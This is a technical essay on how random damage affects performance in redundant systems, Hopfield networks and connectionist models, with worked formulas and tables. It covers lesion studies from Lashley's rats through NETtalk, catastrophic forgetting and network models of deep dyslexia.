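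That line is an average of all-or-nothing outcomes. At $p=0.3$, roughly seven lesions in ten leave performance perfect and the other three destroy it, so no lesioned system ever gets the 70% shown on the graph. At $p=0.5$, the standard deviation between lesions is 50 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the table. Buytendijk's complaint about averaging over very different rats applies fully to this system.

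### Chains, and copies of chains

Many procedures need several parts to work in turn. If a task requires $k$ steps, each carried out by one part, the chain survives with probability $(1-p)^k$. A ten-step chain works 35% of the time after a 10% lesion and 11% after a 20% lesion. Averaged over many random lesions, performance falls steeply at first and then levels off, since further damage usually strikes a chain that is already broken. Thurstone's formula for Lashley's rats, with efficiency proportional to the sixth power of the intact cortex, happens to match the curve for a six-step chain, though a single chain would leave each rat either normal or helpless.

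With $r$ separate copies of the whole chain, the task fails only if every copy fails:

$$\text{average score}=1-\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]^r$$

Copying each step separately does far more good, provided that any surviving copy of one step can feed any surviving copy of the next. The score is then $(1-p^r)^k$. For ten steps:

| Parts destroyed | One chain | 3 whole chains | 3 copies of each step | 100 whole chains |
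|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 72% | 99% | 100% |
| 20% | 11% | 29% | 92% | 100% |
| 30% | 3% | 8% | 76% | 94% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 2% | 52% | 45% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 26% | 9% |

Having three copies of the whole chain helps considerably when damage is light, but under heavy damage it only triples a small chance of success. With a hundred copies, performance stays nearly level at first, then falls rapidly between 30% and 50% damage. A system built entirely from fragile sequences can therefore lose a fifth of its parts with little effect. The averaged curve can be concave, convex or S-shaped, depending on the number of copies and the level at which they can replace one another.

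### What averaging does to all-or-nothing systems

A general result lies behind the last two models. Take any system that either works or fails, and in which losing a part never helps. Call a part critical if, given the current state of all the others, the system works with it and fails without it. Then

$$-\frac{d}{dp}(\text{average score})=\text{expected number of critical parts}$$

Xu (2019), in *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model*, gives an equivalent version and credits Margulis and Russo with finding it independently. The indispensable unit is critical whatever happens to the other 999 parts, so the slope of its curve is always 1. An intact chain of ten steps has ten critical parts, so its curve starts ten times as steep. In both cases the average curve has no jump, even though each system fails all at once.

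But some all-or-nothing systems have steep average curves. Suppose a system works as long as more than half of its 1,001 parts survive. At $p=0.45$ it works 99.9% of the time, and at $p=0.55$ it works 0.1% of the time. Averaging over lesions can't smooth this curve much, because all lesions of a given size have about the same effect.

Mathematicians call this a sharp threshold. According to Xu, the general finding is roughly that one appears unless the outcome depends heavily on very few parts. *Optimal Thresholds for Monotone Non-Boolean Functions* (2025) restates Friedgut and Kalai's theorem that symmetric systems, in which every part has equal influence, always have a sharp threshold. *On The Influences of Variables on Boolean Functions in Product Spaces* (2009) describes a companion theorem by Friedgut that if the parts' total influence is small, the outcome essentially depends on a few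 of them.

When a system with many parts either works or fails, its average performance under increasing random damage should drop abruptly if all the parts matter equally, as equipotentiality holds. A gradual decline probably means that a few parts decide the outcome, which is the reverse of the traditional inference.

The theorems don't apply directly to the linear memory or the vote, because losing a part sometimes improves their performance. They also don't cover a score averaged over many items, which could decline gradually even if each item had a sharp threshold at a different level of damage.

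### How a fully distributed memory can fail suddenly

Signals pass only once through each of the models so far. The network that John Hopfield described in 1982 uses the linear memory's learning rule, but it feeds its outputs back in as inputs. It has $N$ neurons, each at +1 or −1. Every pair shares a connection, whose strength is the product of the two neurons' values, summed over all stored patterns and divided by $N$. The neurons take turns adding up their inputs and switching to the sign of the total, until none changes. A network that starts from a corrupted version of a stored pattern normally settles very close to the original.

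This network does not store each memory in a separate place. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) gives this as the reason the network resists component errors, since many consistent contributions rebuild the signal. Canning's *Ising Spin Models of Partially Connected Neural Networks* (1988) likewise notes that recall stays accurate after the loss of "quite a high percentage" of the connections. Both statements hold when the network stores few patterns for its size.

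Near capacity, recall fails abruptly. Sompolinsky (1988), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks*, reviews the theory he developed with Daniel Amit and Hanoch Gutfreund for very large networks. With fewer than about $0.14N$ stored patterns, a small fraction of the recalled bits are wrong. At $0.14N$ that fraction jumps to one half, the level expected by chance. Derrida (1988), in *Introduction to Neural Network Models*, describes the same event using the overlap $m$, which is 1 for perfect recall and 0 for chance. The overlap drops from about 0.95 to 0, and the network loses all its patterns at once.

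Sompolinsky blames the network's strong nonlinearity and its abundance of feedback. A wrong output in the linear memory does no further harm, but a wrong neuron in Hopfield's network sends wrong signals to all the others, which weakens the signal for the pattern and makes more neurons wrong. The errors also travel round loops and return to the neurons they came from, so the crosstalk gets stronger as recall gets worse.

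Cutting connections pushes a network towards the same edge. Sompolinsky's earlier paper, *Neural networks with nonlinear synapses and a static noise* (1986), treated the random decay of connections as a source of fixed noise. After a random cut, the remaining network behaves like the original one at reduced strength, plus a set of random connections that have nothing to do with the patterns. Canning solved the case exactly as far as the standard approximation allows. If $\alpha$ is the number of patterns divided by the number of connections each neuron has left, recall settles where

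$$m=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\alpha A}}\right)-1,\qquad A=p+\frac{1-p}{(1-\chi)^2}$$

Here $A$ is the factor by which feedback amplifies the variance of the crosstalk, and $\chi=\sqrt{2/(\pi\alpha A)}\;e^{-m^2/(2\alpha A)}$ measures how strongly the neurons respond to a small disturbance. If they pass on a fraction $\chi$ of the disturbance in each round, its total effect is multiplied by $1+\chi+\chi^2+\dots=1/(1-\chi)$. In a lightly loaded network, $\chi$ is tiny and $A$ is close to 1. As recall worsens, more neurons are near their threshold and $\chi$ rises, which increases the noise and worsens recall further.

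At first these effects balance, which gives a stable solution with a high overlap. The equation also has an unstable solution with a lower overlap, and the two solutions approach each other as the load rises. *Phases in a class of associative memories via hidden neurons* (2026) identifies the critical load as the point where they merge. Beyond that load neither solution exists, so recall can't settle near the stored pattern, and the overlap drops from a high value without passing through intermediate ones.

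The table shows the percentage of wrong bits in three memories as damage proceeds. Each memory starts with one pattern for every ten connections. The first is the linear memory. The other two are very large networks with feedback, one with extremely sparse random wiring and one with every neuron connected to every other before the damage.

| Connections cut | One pass, no feedback | Feedback, sparse wiring | Feedback, full wiring |
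|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| 35% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 1.5% | lost |
| 75% | 5.7% | 11% | lost |
| 80% | 7.9% | 19% | lost |
| 85% | 11% | lost | lost |

All three store their patterns by the same rule, and an experimenter might not be able to tell them apart during the first third of the damage. The fully wired network then collapses at about 38% damage, when fewer than 3% of its bits are wrong. Averaging over lesions barely smooths the collapse, because nearly every random cut of the same size has the same effect in a large network. The drop is more rounded in a small network, since some patterns happen to suffer more crosstalk than others.

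A network's capacity, the number of patterns it could hold, is a different measure and declines without any collapse. Under Canning's equations, cutting half the connections at random lowers capacity from about $0.138N$ patterns to about $0.087N$, so capacity per surviving connection rises. Biswas and Venkatesh used a stricter standard, requiring the network to correct errors in a single step, and proved that capacity falls gracefully until each neuron has only about $\log N$ connections left. For a network of 1,000 neurons that only has to keep its patterns stable, not correct errors, their formula gives a capacity of 36 patterns with all connections intact, 19 with half of them and 4 with a tenth.

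The two results are consistent. A lightly loaded network can lose a lot of unused capacity without noticeable harm, but when capacity falls below the number of patterns stored, it loses all of them. How abrupt the loss looks therefore depends on whether the experimenter measures what the damaged network could learn or what it still remembers.

### When the collapse becomes continuous

The performance of the sparse network in the table does decline to chance without a jump. Derrida, Gardner and Zippelius (1987) analysed this network in *An Exactly Solvable Asymmetric Neural Network Model*. Each neuron has an average of $K$ incoming connections from neurons chosen at random from a very large network. The connections in each direction between two neurons are chosen independently, so a neuron rarely receives a direct connection back from one it sends signals to.

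To predict a neuron's state after $t$ steps, one has to trace which neurons influenced it, which neurons influenced those, and so on. This tree has roughly $K^t$ members. If $K$ is much smaller than $\log N$, they are almost always different neurons, so no error comes back round a loop to reinforce itself. The amplification factor is 1, and for large $K$ the overlap changes from one step to the next according to

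$$m_{\text{next}}=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\right)-1$$

Plotted against $m$, the right-hand side is a curve that starts at the origin with slope $\sqrt{2/(\pi\alpha)}$ and flattens as $m$ grows. As long as this initial slope exceeds 1, the curve crosses the diagonal at a positive overlap, where recall settles. Cutting connections raises $\alpha$, which lowers the curve and moves the crossing point towards the origin. The crossing point reaches the origin when $\alpha=2/\pi\approx0.64$. The network in the table starts at $\alpha=0.1$, so it reaches this limit after losing 84% of its connections. After losing 83%, it still recalls something, but nearly a third of the bits are wrong.

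Derrida and colleagues call this transition second-order, meaning continuous, whereas the fully connected symmetric network has a first-order jump. Their model differs from Hopfield's in both sparseness and asymmetry, so it doesn't show which of the two makes the transition continuous. Canning kept the connections symmetric and also found a continuous transition at $2/\pi$ patterns per connection, which shows that sparseness is enough without asymmetry. This result holds only in the limit where the share of surviving connections goes to zero and the survivors are random.

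The dilution must be extreme for the overlap with the stored pattern to fall smoothly to zero. With one connection in a hundred left, the overlap still drops from about 0.64 to zero in one jump. The overlap just before the collapse shrinks only as the sixth root of the fraction of connections that survive, so it is still about 0.15 with one connection in a million left. The brain is roughly that sparse by Canning's figures of ten billion neurons with ten thousand connections each. Those neurons would not meet the condition for the exact solution by Derrida and colleagues, which requires the number of connections per neuron to be much smaller than the logarithm of the number of neurons, here about 23.

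Sparse wiring doesn't guarantee a continuous loss, either. *Chaotic Dynamics of High Order Neural Networks* reports earlier work on memories whose connections each join more than two neurons, where the transition is again a jump. The jump follows from the map above, because connections among $k$ neurons make the signal depend on $m^{k-1}$ instead of $m$. For $k>2$ the curve is flat at the origin, so it can't cross the diagonal at a very small overlap, and the crossing has to disappear at a larger one.

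Limiting the strength of individual connections can also make the loss gradual. According to *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength* (2026), such limits make memories compete, and an overloaded network then degrades progressively. This result is about adding patterns rather than removing connections, but it shows that the way a network fails can change greatly while its storage remains distributed.

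The jump also depends on when the experimenter measures recall. Clark (2025), in *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*, found that above capacity, where no stable memory remains, a network can still pass close to a stored pattern before drifting away. Recall measured while the network is near the pattern changes gracefully with load. The table includes a simple case: with half its connections cut, the fully wired network would get only 1.3% of bits wrong in its first update from a perfect cue, then lose the pattern as updates continued.

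### Telling the systems apart

Distributed storage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a smooth curve. The table, the chain and the indispensable unit have smooth average curves without it, and Hopfield's network can collapse despite it. Two better indicators of how a system is built are how much lesions of the same size differ in their effects and how the loss is divided among items.

| System | Average curve | Lesions of equal size | Loss across items |
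|---|---|---|---|
| Linear memory | Nearly flat, then falling | Almost identical | A scattering of errors over all items |
| One unit per item | Straight line | Almost identical in total | Some items vanish, the rest are untouched |
| Vote of rules | Nearly flat, then falling | Almost identical | Closest votes change first |
| One indispensable unit | Straight line | No effect or total failure | All items or none |
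| Single chain | Steep, then flat | No effect or total failure | All items or none |
| Hopfield network near capacity | Nearly flat, then a cliff | Almost identical | All items together |

The table and the indispensable unit have the same average performance curve, but results from a handful of individual lesions would distinguish them. The table and the linear memory both vary little from lesion to lesion, so distinguishing them requires testing the same items repeatedly after one lesion. The table would fail completely on a fixed set of items, while the linear memory's errors would be spread thinly across all of them.

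The linear memory and the vote give similar results on both measurements because they use the same arithmetic. An experimenter could tell them apart by adding more information to the system. Each new pattern stored in the memory makes all the old ones a little noisier, while rules that have their own separate parts need not interfere with one another.

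## Simulated lesions in connectionist networks

The formulas for random damage describe memories with random contents and very simple wiring. From the late 1970s, researchers also damaged networks that had learned particular tasks. They could make many different lesions in copies of one network, which Lashley could not do with a rat, and they already knew how the network stored what it had learned.

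### Lashley's experiments on a model memory

In 1978 C. C. Wood ran lesion experiments on an associative memory model that Anderson, Silverstein and colleagues presented in *Distinctive Features, Categorical Perception, and Probability Learning* (1977). The model stores its memories in the same set of connections, following the product rule of the linear memory analysed above.

Wood removed parts of the network and tested what it could still recall. Some results resembled Lashley's mass action, but others looked like localised deficits, as if particular units held particular associations.

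A small example shows how one learning rule can produce both. Suppose eight input units, each at +1 or −1, feed one output unit, which has to answer +1 to pattern A and −1 to pattern B. Under the product rule, each connection ends up with A's value minus B's, so it is zero where the patterns agree and +2 or −2 where they differ. If they differ on $d$ units, the output unit's total for pattern A is

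$$\sum_i (x_i^A-x_i^B)\,x_i^A=2d$$

If patterns A and B differ on all eight units, the total is 16 and losing any unit reduces it by 2, so the damage follows both of Lashley's principles. If the patterns differ on only one unit, the total is 2 and comes entirely from that unit. Removing it abolishes the discrimination, while removing the other seven has no effect. The difference between the two cases comes from the patterns, since the learning rule treated all eight connections alike, but an experimenter might conclude that the second network has a special place for telling A from B.

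Dean questioned the parallel with Lashley in a comment published in 1980. The two cases certainly differ greatly in scale, since a localised deficit in the example requires losing one particular unit, whereas even a small lesion in a rat destroys many cells. But the example still shows that a selective deficit is weak evidence of local storage, just as the previous section showed that a smooth decline is weak evidence of distributed storage.

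Later simulations found that the arrangement of damage matters in other ways. *Patterns of Functional Damage in Neural Network Models of Associative Memory* predicts that several separate lesions will impair a spatially organised memory more than a single lesion of the same total size. One possible reason is that if units connect mainly to their neighbours, a lesion also weakens the units around its edge. Four equal round lesions have twice as much edge as one round lesion of the same total area.

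Damage to both sides of the brain can be catastrophic, while a comparable amount of damage to one side often has little effect. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, found the same contrast in a distributed network with feedback and in simpler networks without feedback. Lashley's principle of mass action, taken strictly, would predict no difference. Distributed networks therefore don't necessarily obey the principle, although people often cite it as evidence for them.

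### The argument of 1986

Connectionists made their best-known case for distributed representations in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). In a chapter of the first volume, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart argued that the best psychological evidence for these representations was how closely their strengths and weaknesses matched those of the human mind. The similarities included resistance to damage, recall from partial descriptions, and generalisation from one item to similar ones.

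Hinton and colleagues attributed all of these properties to how a distributed memory learns. Storing an item changes a very large number of connections very slightly. No single connection therefore contributes much to any item, so losing a few does little damage.

Hinton and colleagues also suggested thinking of such a memory as a very large set of plausible inferences. Each unit stands for a small feature of an item, and each connection for a "microinference" from one feature to another. For example, a positive connection between "has hooves" and "eats grass" makes each feature more likely to switch on when the other is active. The network settles on a pattern of features that violates fewer of these inferences than any similar pattern. A false memory can satisfy these inferences as well as a true one, and they thought this was also true of human memory.

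The chapter's account already resembles a heuristic ensemble, since it describes many partly fitting rules acting at once, each to the degree that it is relevant. But in a heuristic ensemble, different rules may serve different inputs and have nothing else in common, whereas everything the network knows shares the connections that carry microinferences. For the connectionists of 1986, a distributed memory and a large collection of small rules were two descriptions of the same network, so graceful degradation could not favour one over the other.

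Hinton and colleagues applied their claim only inside specialised modules. McClelland and Rumelhart's chapter *Amnesia and Distributed Memory* likewise defended distributed storage, at least within localised regions. Hinton and colleagues also conceded that some local models have several of the same virtues as distributed ones. If each concept has its own unit but activity spreads from it to related concepts, many units are active at once, and it becomes hard to say whether the representation is local or distributed.

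### How the network reads the code

A calculation in the 1986 chapter shows how strongly damage tolerance can depend on the rest of the network. The network maps a word's spelling to its meaning. Each unit in a middle layer responds to a set of words, such as those that begin with a certain letter, and sends a signal to every semantic feature of any word in that set. A semantic feature switches on only if it receives a signal from every active middle unit.

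All the features of the right word switch on. A wrong feature can also switch on if each active unit happens to serve some other word that has it. If a fraction $\rho$ of words have the feature, each middle unit serves $w$ words and each word activates $u$ middle units, the probability of this is

$$f=\left[1-(1-\rho)^{w-1}\right]^{u}$$

Suppose that 1% of words have a given feature, each unit responds to 200 words and each word activates 100 units. A wrong feature has about one chance in two million of switching on. If half the middle units fail and features need signals only from the remaining units, the chance rises to about one in 1,400. If four-fifths fail, it is one in 18. Each additional loss among the word's units multiplies the chance of error by about 1.16, so the decline has no sudden break.

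Cutting connections, by contrast, leaves all the middle units active, so each feature still requires 100 signals and a single missing connection keeps it off. If 1% of the connections are cut at random, a correct feature has a 37% chance of keeping all 100. The network therefore loses nearly two-thirds of each word's meaning on average, even though its code is as distributed as before.

Hinton and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed lowering the threshold. With a threshold of 95 signals, the same damage turns off fewer than one correct feature in a thousand, but the chance of a wrong feature switching on rises from one in two million to about one in 400. They noted that adding more middle units could reduce this error again. The network's tolerance of damage comes from spare units and a lower threshold as well as from the distributed code.

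### Twenty words in a Boltzmann machine

Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski trained a small network on a similar task. It had 30 letter units, 20 middle units and 30 semantic units, and it learned 20 three-letter words, each with a random set of semantic features as its meaning. The network was a Boltzmann machine, in which units switch on and off at random with probabilities that depend on their inputs. Such a network settles into an answer gradually rather than computing one in a single pass. As it settles, the semantic units influence one another, which tends to correct small mistakes.

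After long training, the network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. The experimenters then removed one middle unit at a time, and the network made errors in 1.4% of 10,000 tests. If each word had depended on its own middle unit, every removal would have made one word in twenty fail completely, an error rate of 5%. The distributed network therefore made fewer errors on average, and it spread them over several words.

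However, in 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of another word. The missing unit had left the semantic units with an ambiguous input, and their interactions resolved it to the wrong word. Average accuracy would decline only slightly, but most of the individual failures were total. Hinton and colleagues compared these substitutions to the errors of some patients with reading disorders, who may say "apricot" when shown "peach".

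### Relearning after damage

The next experiment added random noise to every connection to or from a middle unit. This reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. (The starting figure was slightly lower than before because the experimenters made the network answer more quickly.) When they retrained the network, it improved much faster than it had at the same level of accuracy during its original training.

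Hinton and colleagues explained this with a geometrical argument: noise added to a nearly perfect set of connections produces an unusual kind of imperfect set. A simple case with two connections shows the idea. Let $a$ and $b$ be their distances from the ideal strengths, and let the network's error be

$$E=50a^2+\tfrac12 b^2$$

The error is a hundred times more sensitive to $a$ than to $b$. Training changes each connection in proportion to the slope of the error, so with a step size of 0.01, one step eliminates $a$ but reduces $b$ by only 1%. Late in the original training, nearly all the remaining error therefore comes from $b$.

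Noise disturbs both connections equally, but almost all the new error comes from $a$, and one step of retraining removes 99% of it. During the original training, when only $b$ was wrong, the same improvement from the same total error would have taken about 230 steps.

This explanation does not require a distributed representation. The two connections could belong to separate items, each with its own unit, and relearning would still be fast. The same caution applies to Lashley's method of retraining rats. A rat may relearn quickly because the damage left errors that are easy to correct, whatever form its memory takes.

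More strangely, the network also improved on words left out of the retraining, even though their meanings were unrelated to those of the retrained words. Hinton and colleagues called this recovery a "qualitative signature" of distributed representations, since a network with a separate unit for each word would not show it. cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, an online recreation of the experiment, sets half the connections to zero and retrains the network on 18 of the 20 words. Accuracy on the other two partly recovers.

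A single linear output unit shows why this happens. Suppose it has $N$ inputs and that its connections were correct for every item before damage added a random error to each of them. Retraining on $K$ items removes the errors that affect those items. Because the items share connections, this also removes part of the error on an item left out. For random input patterns,

$$\frac{\text{average squared error after retraining}}{\text{average squared error before retraining}}=1-\frac{K}{N}$$

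Retraining 18 items reduces the squared error on an item omitted from retraining by 60% in a network with 30 inputs, but by less than 2% in one with 1,000. A large, lightly loaded memory could therefore be fully distributed and still show almost no recovery of omitted items.

If retraining a damaged network on some words also restores others, that recovery is better evidence than a smooth degradation curve, because it shows that the words share something, though not necessarily their representations. Suppose each word has its own unit and all the units send their signals through one pathway. If damage weakens the pathway, retraining on some words will strengthen it and restore the others too. An experimenter would have to rule out such damage before treating the recovery as a sign of distributed storage.

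### NETtalk

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a much larger network, NETtalk, to turn written English into speech sounds. It took seven letters at a time and produced a sound for the middle one, using the others as context. The standard version had 203 input units, 80 hidden units (units between input and output) and 26 output units, with 18,629 adjustable connection strengths. It was trained on 1,024 words of a child's conversation and reached 95% accuracy after 50 passes through them.

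Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged their NETtalk network by changing every connection by a random amount. Changes of up to 0.5 in either direction had little effect, even though the average connection strength was only about 0.8. Larger changes caused a gradual decline in performance. After changes of up to 1.2, the network relearned much faster than it had improved from the same level of accuracy during its original training. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that no single unit or connection was essential.

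The experiment also let them estimate how precisely the network stored its knowledge. The tolerable changes averaged 0.25, and nearly all the connections lay between −2 and +2, so about 16 distinct values, or four bits, would have been enough for each connection. Much of the tolerance arose because the task didn't require very precise connection strengths.

The hidden units used a code between local and fully distributed. On average, about a fifth of them were highly active for a given input, which is too many for a local code, but most of the rest were almost inactive. One unit responded only to vowels, while most were involved in several regularities of English spelling. Networks trained from different starting points ended up with completely different connection strengths, but they grouped letters and sounds in similar ways.

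English spelling also helped make the decline gradual. A version with no hidden units, only direct connections from letters to sounds, reached 82% accuracy on the 1,000 most common words. The best network with a hidden layer in the same comparison reached 98%. Most sounds are therefore fairly easy to guess from the letters, and a damaged network can lose many of the finer distinctions before it gets these easy sounds wrong.

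The scoring was also lenient because it counted individual sounds rather than whole words. If a network gets 95% of sounds right and its errors are independent, it pronounces about 74% of six-sound words perfectly. At 80% of sounds, that falls to about 26%, so the same damage looks much more severe when whole words are scored.

### Is fault tolerance automatic?

The rival view in 1986 allowed for more than one cell per concept. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, considered the common objection that about 100,000 neurons die each day, so a person with only one cell for each concept would keep losing concepts. He answered that three or five copies of each unit, some distance apart, would solve the problem.

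The arithmetic supports him. With 100 billion neurons, that death rate would destroy about 3% of them in 80 years, so a concept stored in one neuron would have about a 3% chance of being lost. The chance of losing all three neurons for a concept would be about one in 40,000, and of losing all five, about one in 47 million. Feldman did not think that cell death ruled out the one-cell theory. He rejected it for other reasons, mainly the number of things a brain has to represent.

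Engineers had a practical reason to investigate the claim that distributed networks tolerate faults automatically. Many networks of the period learned by backpropagation, which measures the error at the output and works backwards to adjust each connection. This optimizes only the intact network's performance, which does not guarantee good performance after damage.

Suppose two hidden units carry nearly the same signal $h$, and the output should also equal $h$. The network could add half of each signal, or it could subtract nine times the second from ten times the first. Both versions use two units and give the right answer. If the first unit fails, the output becomes $0.5h$ in the first version and $-9h$ in the second. Ordinary training may not favor the safer version, because both have the same error before damage.

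In 1990 Carlo Séquin and Reed Clay switched off randomly chosen hidden units during training, much as dropout later did, and their networks learned to withstand such faults. This training would strongly penalise the second version in the example above, because that version would often have to answer with one of its two units missing. Bruce Segee and Michael Carter reported in 1991 that networks pruned of surplus units were about as tolerant of lost connections as unpruned ones, so spare capacity doesn't help much unless the network has been trained to use it when other parts fail.

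These results narrow the 1986 argument. A distributed network can resist damage, but its resistance depends on the solution that training happened to find.

### Five kinds of damage

Wood removed parts of a network, while the NETtalk experiment added noise to connections. Researchers long treated such methods as more or less interchangeable, and several early comparisons had found that different methods led to much the same errors. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) found five methods in common use: cutting connections, adding noise to them, removing units, adding noise to the units' activity, and weakening all connections by the same factor.

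Some differences are visible in the arithmetic of a single unit. Let $S=\sum_i w_i x_i$ be its total input before damage.

| Damage | Average input afterwards | Variance of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Cut each connection with probability $p$ | $(1-p)S$ | $p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2$ |
| Add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each connection | $S$ | $\sigma^2\sum_i x_i^2$ |
| Multiply every connection by $1-p$ | $(1-p)S$ | 0 |

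Cutting connections weakens the signal and adds some randomness. If a unit has many inputs of similar strength, the randomness is relatively small, and the effect is close to weakening every connection. Adding noise to the weights leaves the average signal unchanged but gives new influence to connections that training had set near zero. A unit therefore receives more of this noise from an item with many active features than from an item with few.

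Lambon Ralph and colleagues found that the method of damaging their network affected which objects it had trouble naming. Cutting connections impaired the naming of all kinds of objects, while adding noise impaired the naming of animals more than that of artefacts. They proposed that two brain diseases might damage the same system in these two ways.

Guest and colleagues tried to replicate the result twice and succeeded once. The apparent effect of the type of damage depended on the training set, because animals and artefacts differed in their average number of features and in how often those features occurred together. With the items from an earlier study of the same model, cutting connections impaired artefacts more than animals.

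In a second model, which learned sequences of everyday actions, all the methods of damage except uniform weakening had equivalent effects. How much the method matters therefore varies between models. A researcher who uses one method on one set of items can't tell whether the resulting curve reflects the form of storage, the items or the kind of damage.

### When new learning does the damage

A network that can survive heavy random damage may still lose what it has learned when it is trained on one new fact. French (1991) argued in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* that this loss, called catastrophic forgetting, results directly from the overlap of distributed representations. It can occur even when a network is far below capacity, whereas Hopfield's network collapses when it stores too many patterns.

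French trained a network with eight inputs, eight hidden units and eight outputs on eleven associations, then on a twelfth. When he tested one of the first eleven, at least one output unit was almost always completely wrong. He measured how many rounds of training the network needed to relearn the old association.

To test whether overlap caused the problem, French changed the training so that each item relied on fewer hidden units. After each pass, the procedure slightly raised the activity of the most active units and lowered that of the others, then adjusted the connections to match. He measured the overlap between two patterns as the smaller of their two activities at each unit, averaged over the layer.

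| Hidden units strengthened | Average rounds to relearn the old item |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

Relearning was fastest and the overlap between patterns was lowest with one or two strengthened units. French stopped every run at 500 rounds, so the highest average relearning times may be underestimates. The experiment was very small, but overlap and relearning time changed together closely enough to support his explanation.

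A distributed network can withstand damage but not new learning because the two change its connections differently. Consider a linear unit with $N$ connections. A random change pushes its output up through some connections and down through others, so most of the effect cancels. Learning a new item changes the connections in a pattern that matches the new input. If an old input overlaps with it, the changes add up instead. For two changes of the same overall size,

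$$\frac{\text{typical disturbance from learning}}{\text{typical disturbance from random damage}}=c\sqrt N$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the old and new inputs, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they point in the same direction. With 1,000 connections and a cosine of 0.5, learning disturbs the old item about 16 times as much as random damage does. Making the network larger therefore protects the old item better against noise, but not against learning a similar new item.

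Forgetting can therefore help distinguish overlapping codes from dedicated units in cases where random lesions can't. French's extreme example of local storage was a look-up table, which can add entries without disturbing the others. Keeping entries separate in this way leaves it unable to generalise.

Some systems lie between local and fully distributed representation. Sparse Distributed Memory, which French discusses, has a million storage locations and writes each item to about a thousand of them. Two unrelated items would share only about one location on average, so storing new items causes little forgetting until the memory approaches its limit of somewhat under 100,000 items. Each item is also spread widely enough to resist damage, since a random lesion that destroyed half the locations would still leave it with about 500.

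The brain may avoid the problem by using two learning systems. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, noted that damage to the hippocampal system disrupts recent memories but leaves remote ones intact. They proposed that new memories first change synapses in that system, which can later reinstate them in the neocortex. The neocortex can then learn gradually, mixing new material with old. On this account, the neocortex can keep the advantages of overlapping representations because it doesn't have to store each new experience immediately.

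## Brain-damaged patients and the networks built to model them

McClelland and colleagues inferred two learning systems from a selective loss of memory. Neuropsychologists had reasoned this way for decades, using what a patient lost as evidence that the mind had separate parts. Lashley had instead argued from how much a rat lost that knowledge was spread out. The neuropsychologists' argument is weakened if a distributed network without separate parts can produce the same selective losses. From the late 1980s, researchers investigated this by building networks to imitate particular kinds of patient.

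### Why two patients are better than one

A patient who does much better on one task than on another shows a single dissociation. This is weak evidence for separate components, because the second task may be harder, so any damage affects it first. Another patient with the opposite pattern rules out that explanation, and the two together form a double dissociation.

Bullinaria gives a well-known example from reading in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. Patient KT could read every regular word and every made-up word, but only 47% of irregular words, which break the usual rules of spelling. Patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Some researchers concluded that readers have one system for applying spelling rules and another for recognising whole words.

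Some double dissociations are less convincing. Suppose that two tasks each need ten steps, and that the brain has three copies of each step for task A and a hundred copies of the whole chain for task B. By the formulas given earlier, a patient who has lost 30% of the parts will score 76% on A and 94% on B, while a patient who has lost 50% will score 26% on A and 9% on B. The patients have opposite deficits even though they differ only in the amount of damage.

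The first patient does better than the second on both tasks, as must happen whenever patients differ only in the amount of damage and more damage never improves performance. A stronger double dissociation has a crossover, in which each patient does better than the other on one task. KT and WB show this crossover.

Even a crossover double dissociation doesn't prove that there are separate modules. Damage to different parts of the visual cortex causes blindness in different parts of the visual field, although the cortex contains a continuous map with no natural dividing line. Shallice gave this example in 1988, along with several other systems that could produce double dissociations without modules. But he knew of no sign that two lesions in a "properly distributed network" could produce a strong double dissociation.

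### Reading "river" as "ocean"

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, make semantic errors, such as reading "river" as "ocean". Nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals", and many make mixed errors, such as reading "shirt" as "skirt". Most earlier explanations required damage in more than one place, which left it unclear why the errors so regularly occur together.

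In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice showed that a single lesion could cause all of them. Plaut and Shallice (1993) describe the network in *Deep Dyslexia*. It was more elaborate than its predecessor, a Boltzmann machine that had learned 20 words, and it learned 40 words from five categories, including animals and foods. It had 28 letter units, 40 middle units and 68 units for features of meaning, such as having legs or being found on farms. Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units. Over several rounds, these signals turned a rough first guess into the exact meaning of a known word. This stable pattern is called an attractor, and the starting patterns that lead to it make up its basin.

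Hinton and Shallice removed units or connections at random, or added noise to the connections, and tested all 40 words after each lesion. They counted a response only if the network's final pattern was close to the meaning of one word and clearly further from all the others. Otherwise they recorded an omission.

Nearly every type of lesion produced semantic, visual and mixed errors more often than expected by chance. Lesions near the letter units caused relatively more visual errors, and lesions near the meaning units caused relatively more semantic ones. Oddly, damage to the clean-up system alone could also cause visual errors, even though that system isn't directly connected to the letter units.

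A network has difficulty turning similar inputs, such as the spellings "cat" and "cot", into very different outputs in a single pass. It can instead give the two words fairly similar first guesses, as long as each falls inside the right basin, and the clean-up system then pulls them apart. If damage shifts the boundary between the basins, the normal first guess for "cat" may end up at "cot".

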